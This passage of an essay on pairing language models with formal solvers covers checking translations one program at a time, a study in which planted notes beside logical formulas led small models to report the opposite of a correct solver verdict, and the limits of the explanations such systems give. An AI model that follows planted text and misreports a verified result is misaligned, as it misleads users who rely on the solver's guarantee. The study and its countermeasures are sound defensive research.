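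Kirsch (2026), in *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers*, shows how to check such a translation one program at a time. The system runs the source program, translates it, and runs the translation. It then converts the translation's result back into the source language's terms and compares the two results on the values the translator is declared to preserve. If the source is a Python program that computes 2 × 120 + 40 and the translation computes (120 + 40) × 2, the results are 280 and 320, and the check fails. Nobody can run the English question about Royce. A person or a language model can answer it, but then the check compares the formalization with that reader's understanding of the question.

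Kirsch also grades each translator by what it guarantees, and a chain of translators gets the lowest grade among them. In his main example, a C program passes through three translations before it reaches a solver. The first translator is an ordinary compiler whose output the system can reproduce but can't check for meaning, so the checked part begins with the second translation. He writes that the method applies to any pair of languages if "both have defined meaning". His measurements need independent confirmation, because he states that language models wrote all the code and most of the paper, and that no human reviewed either for semantic correctness. The argument for comparing two defined meanings doesn't depend on that code.

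Sufficiently restricted English can have a defined meaning, as with the PrOntoQA sentences that McGinness and Baumgartner's grammar could parse. But a system with such a grammar does not need a language model to do the translation.

Formal verification also depends on informal assumptions. Kirsch has to assume that each interpreter matches the official definition of its language, which may be a manual in ordinary prose. In the podcast, Cook similarly says that proofs of software usually depend on the assumption that the microprocessor works. But engineers can test one processor or interpreter over years of use, whereas each new English question requires a new assumption that the system has translated it correctly.

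### From the solver's output to the user's answer

In many systems, a language model also turns the solver's output back into prose. As with translation, the solver doesn't check this step. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, isolated it by giving models a correct verdict and asking them to report it.

One experiment used generated logical formulas with 8 or 10 variables. Z3 decided whether each was satisfiable, and a separate check confirmed every verdict. Five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters then received each formula with its verdict and had to state the conclusion. With neutral prompts, the models reversed the verdict in only 4 of 240 trials, all from Llama 3.1 8B.

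The researchers then planted false text, either inside the formula or in a note beside it. In one note, for example, they wrote that the verdict came from an outdated encoding and that the opposite was true. The models now reversed 61% of the verdicts, with rates ranging from 28% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 91% for gpt-oss-20B. A note that contained no command was among the most effective, with 71% of verdicts reversed. In more than half of the reversals, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion, so a program that checked only the repeated verdict would not have detected these errors.

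Prompting the models to distrust the formula and the notes reduced reversals to 14%, but a new note written to counter that prompt raised the rate to 43%. The reliable solution is to replace the model in this step with a fixed rule that converts "unsat" into "the property holds". Planted text then cannot change the conclusion, so the reversal rate is zero by design.

These results don't give a rate for deployed systems, because the study tested only small models and used templated attacks. Without an attack, reversals were rare compared with the mistranslation rates for ordinary text. But a system that lets the model report a verdict without running the solver, as one condition of the contract study did, loses the solver's guarantee even when nobody attacks it. A fixed rule is also easy to write only for simple output, such as a "yes" or "no". A user who wants to know why a long proof works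 will probably still need a model's explanation, which the kernel doesn't check.

In Amazon's service, the customer instead reads the chatbot's original answer while the solver checks a translation of it, so no model has to explain the solver's verdict to the customer. The risk is then that the translation leaves out part of the answer, as with the fake doctor's note.

### How the model arrived at the translation

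Even if the translation is perfect and a fixed rule reports the result, the displayed reasoning shows why the answer is correct but not how the language model worked out what to write. With Amazon's service, the chatbot composes its answer first, and the solver then finds the rules that support it. The solver would cite the same rules if the chatbot had guessed. Those rules explain why the answer complies with the policy, which may be all that a regulator needs, but not why the chatbot gave it. The service therefore can't "show customers exactly why a model arrived at an outcome", although Amazon (2024) said it would when announcing it.

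In a translate-then-execute system, the formalization produces the answer, but nothing explains why the model chose that formalization. If the program is right, this doesn't matter to someone who wants only that answer, but it does matter to someone deciding whether to trust the system with the next question, because a model that memorized the program from its training data may fail when the wording changes.
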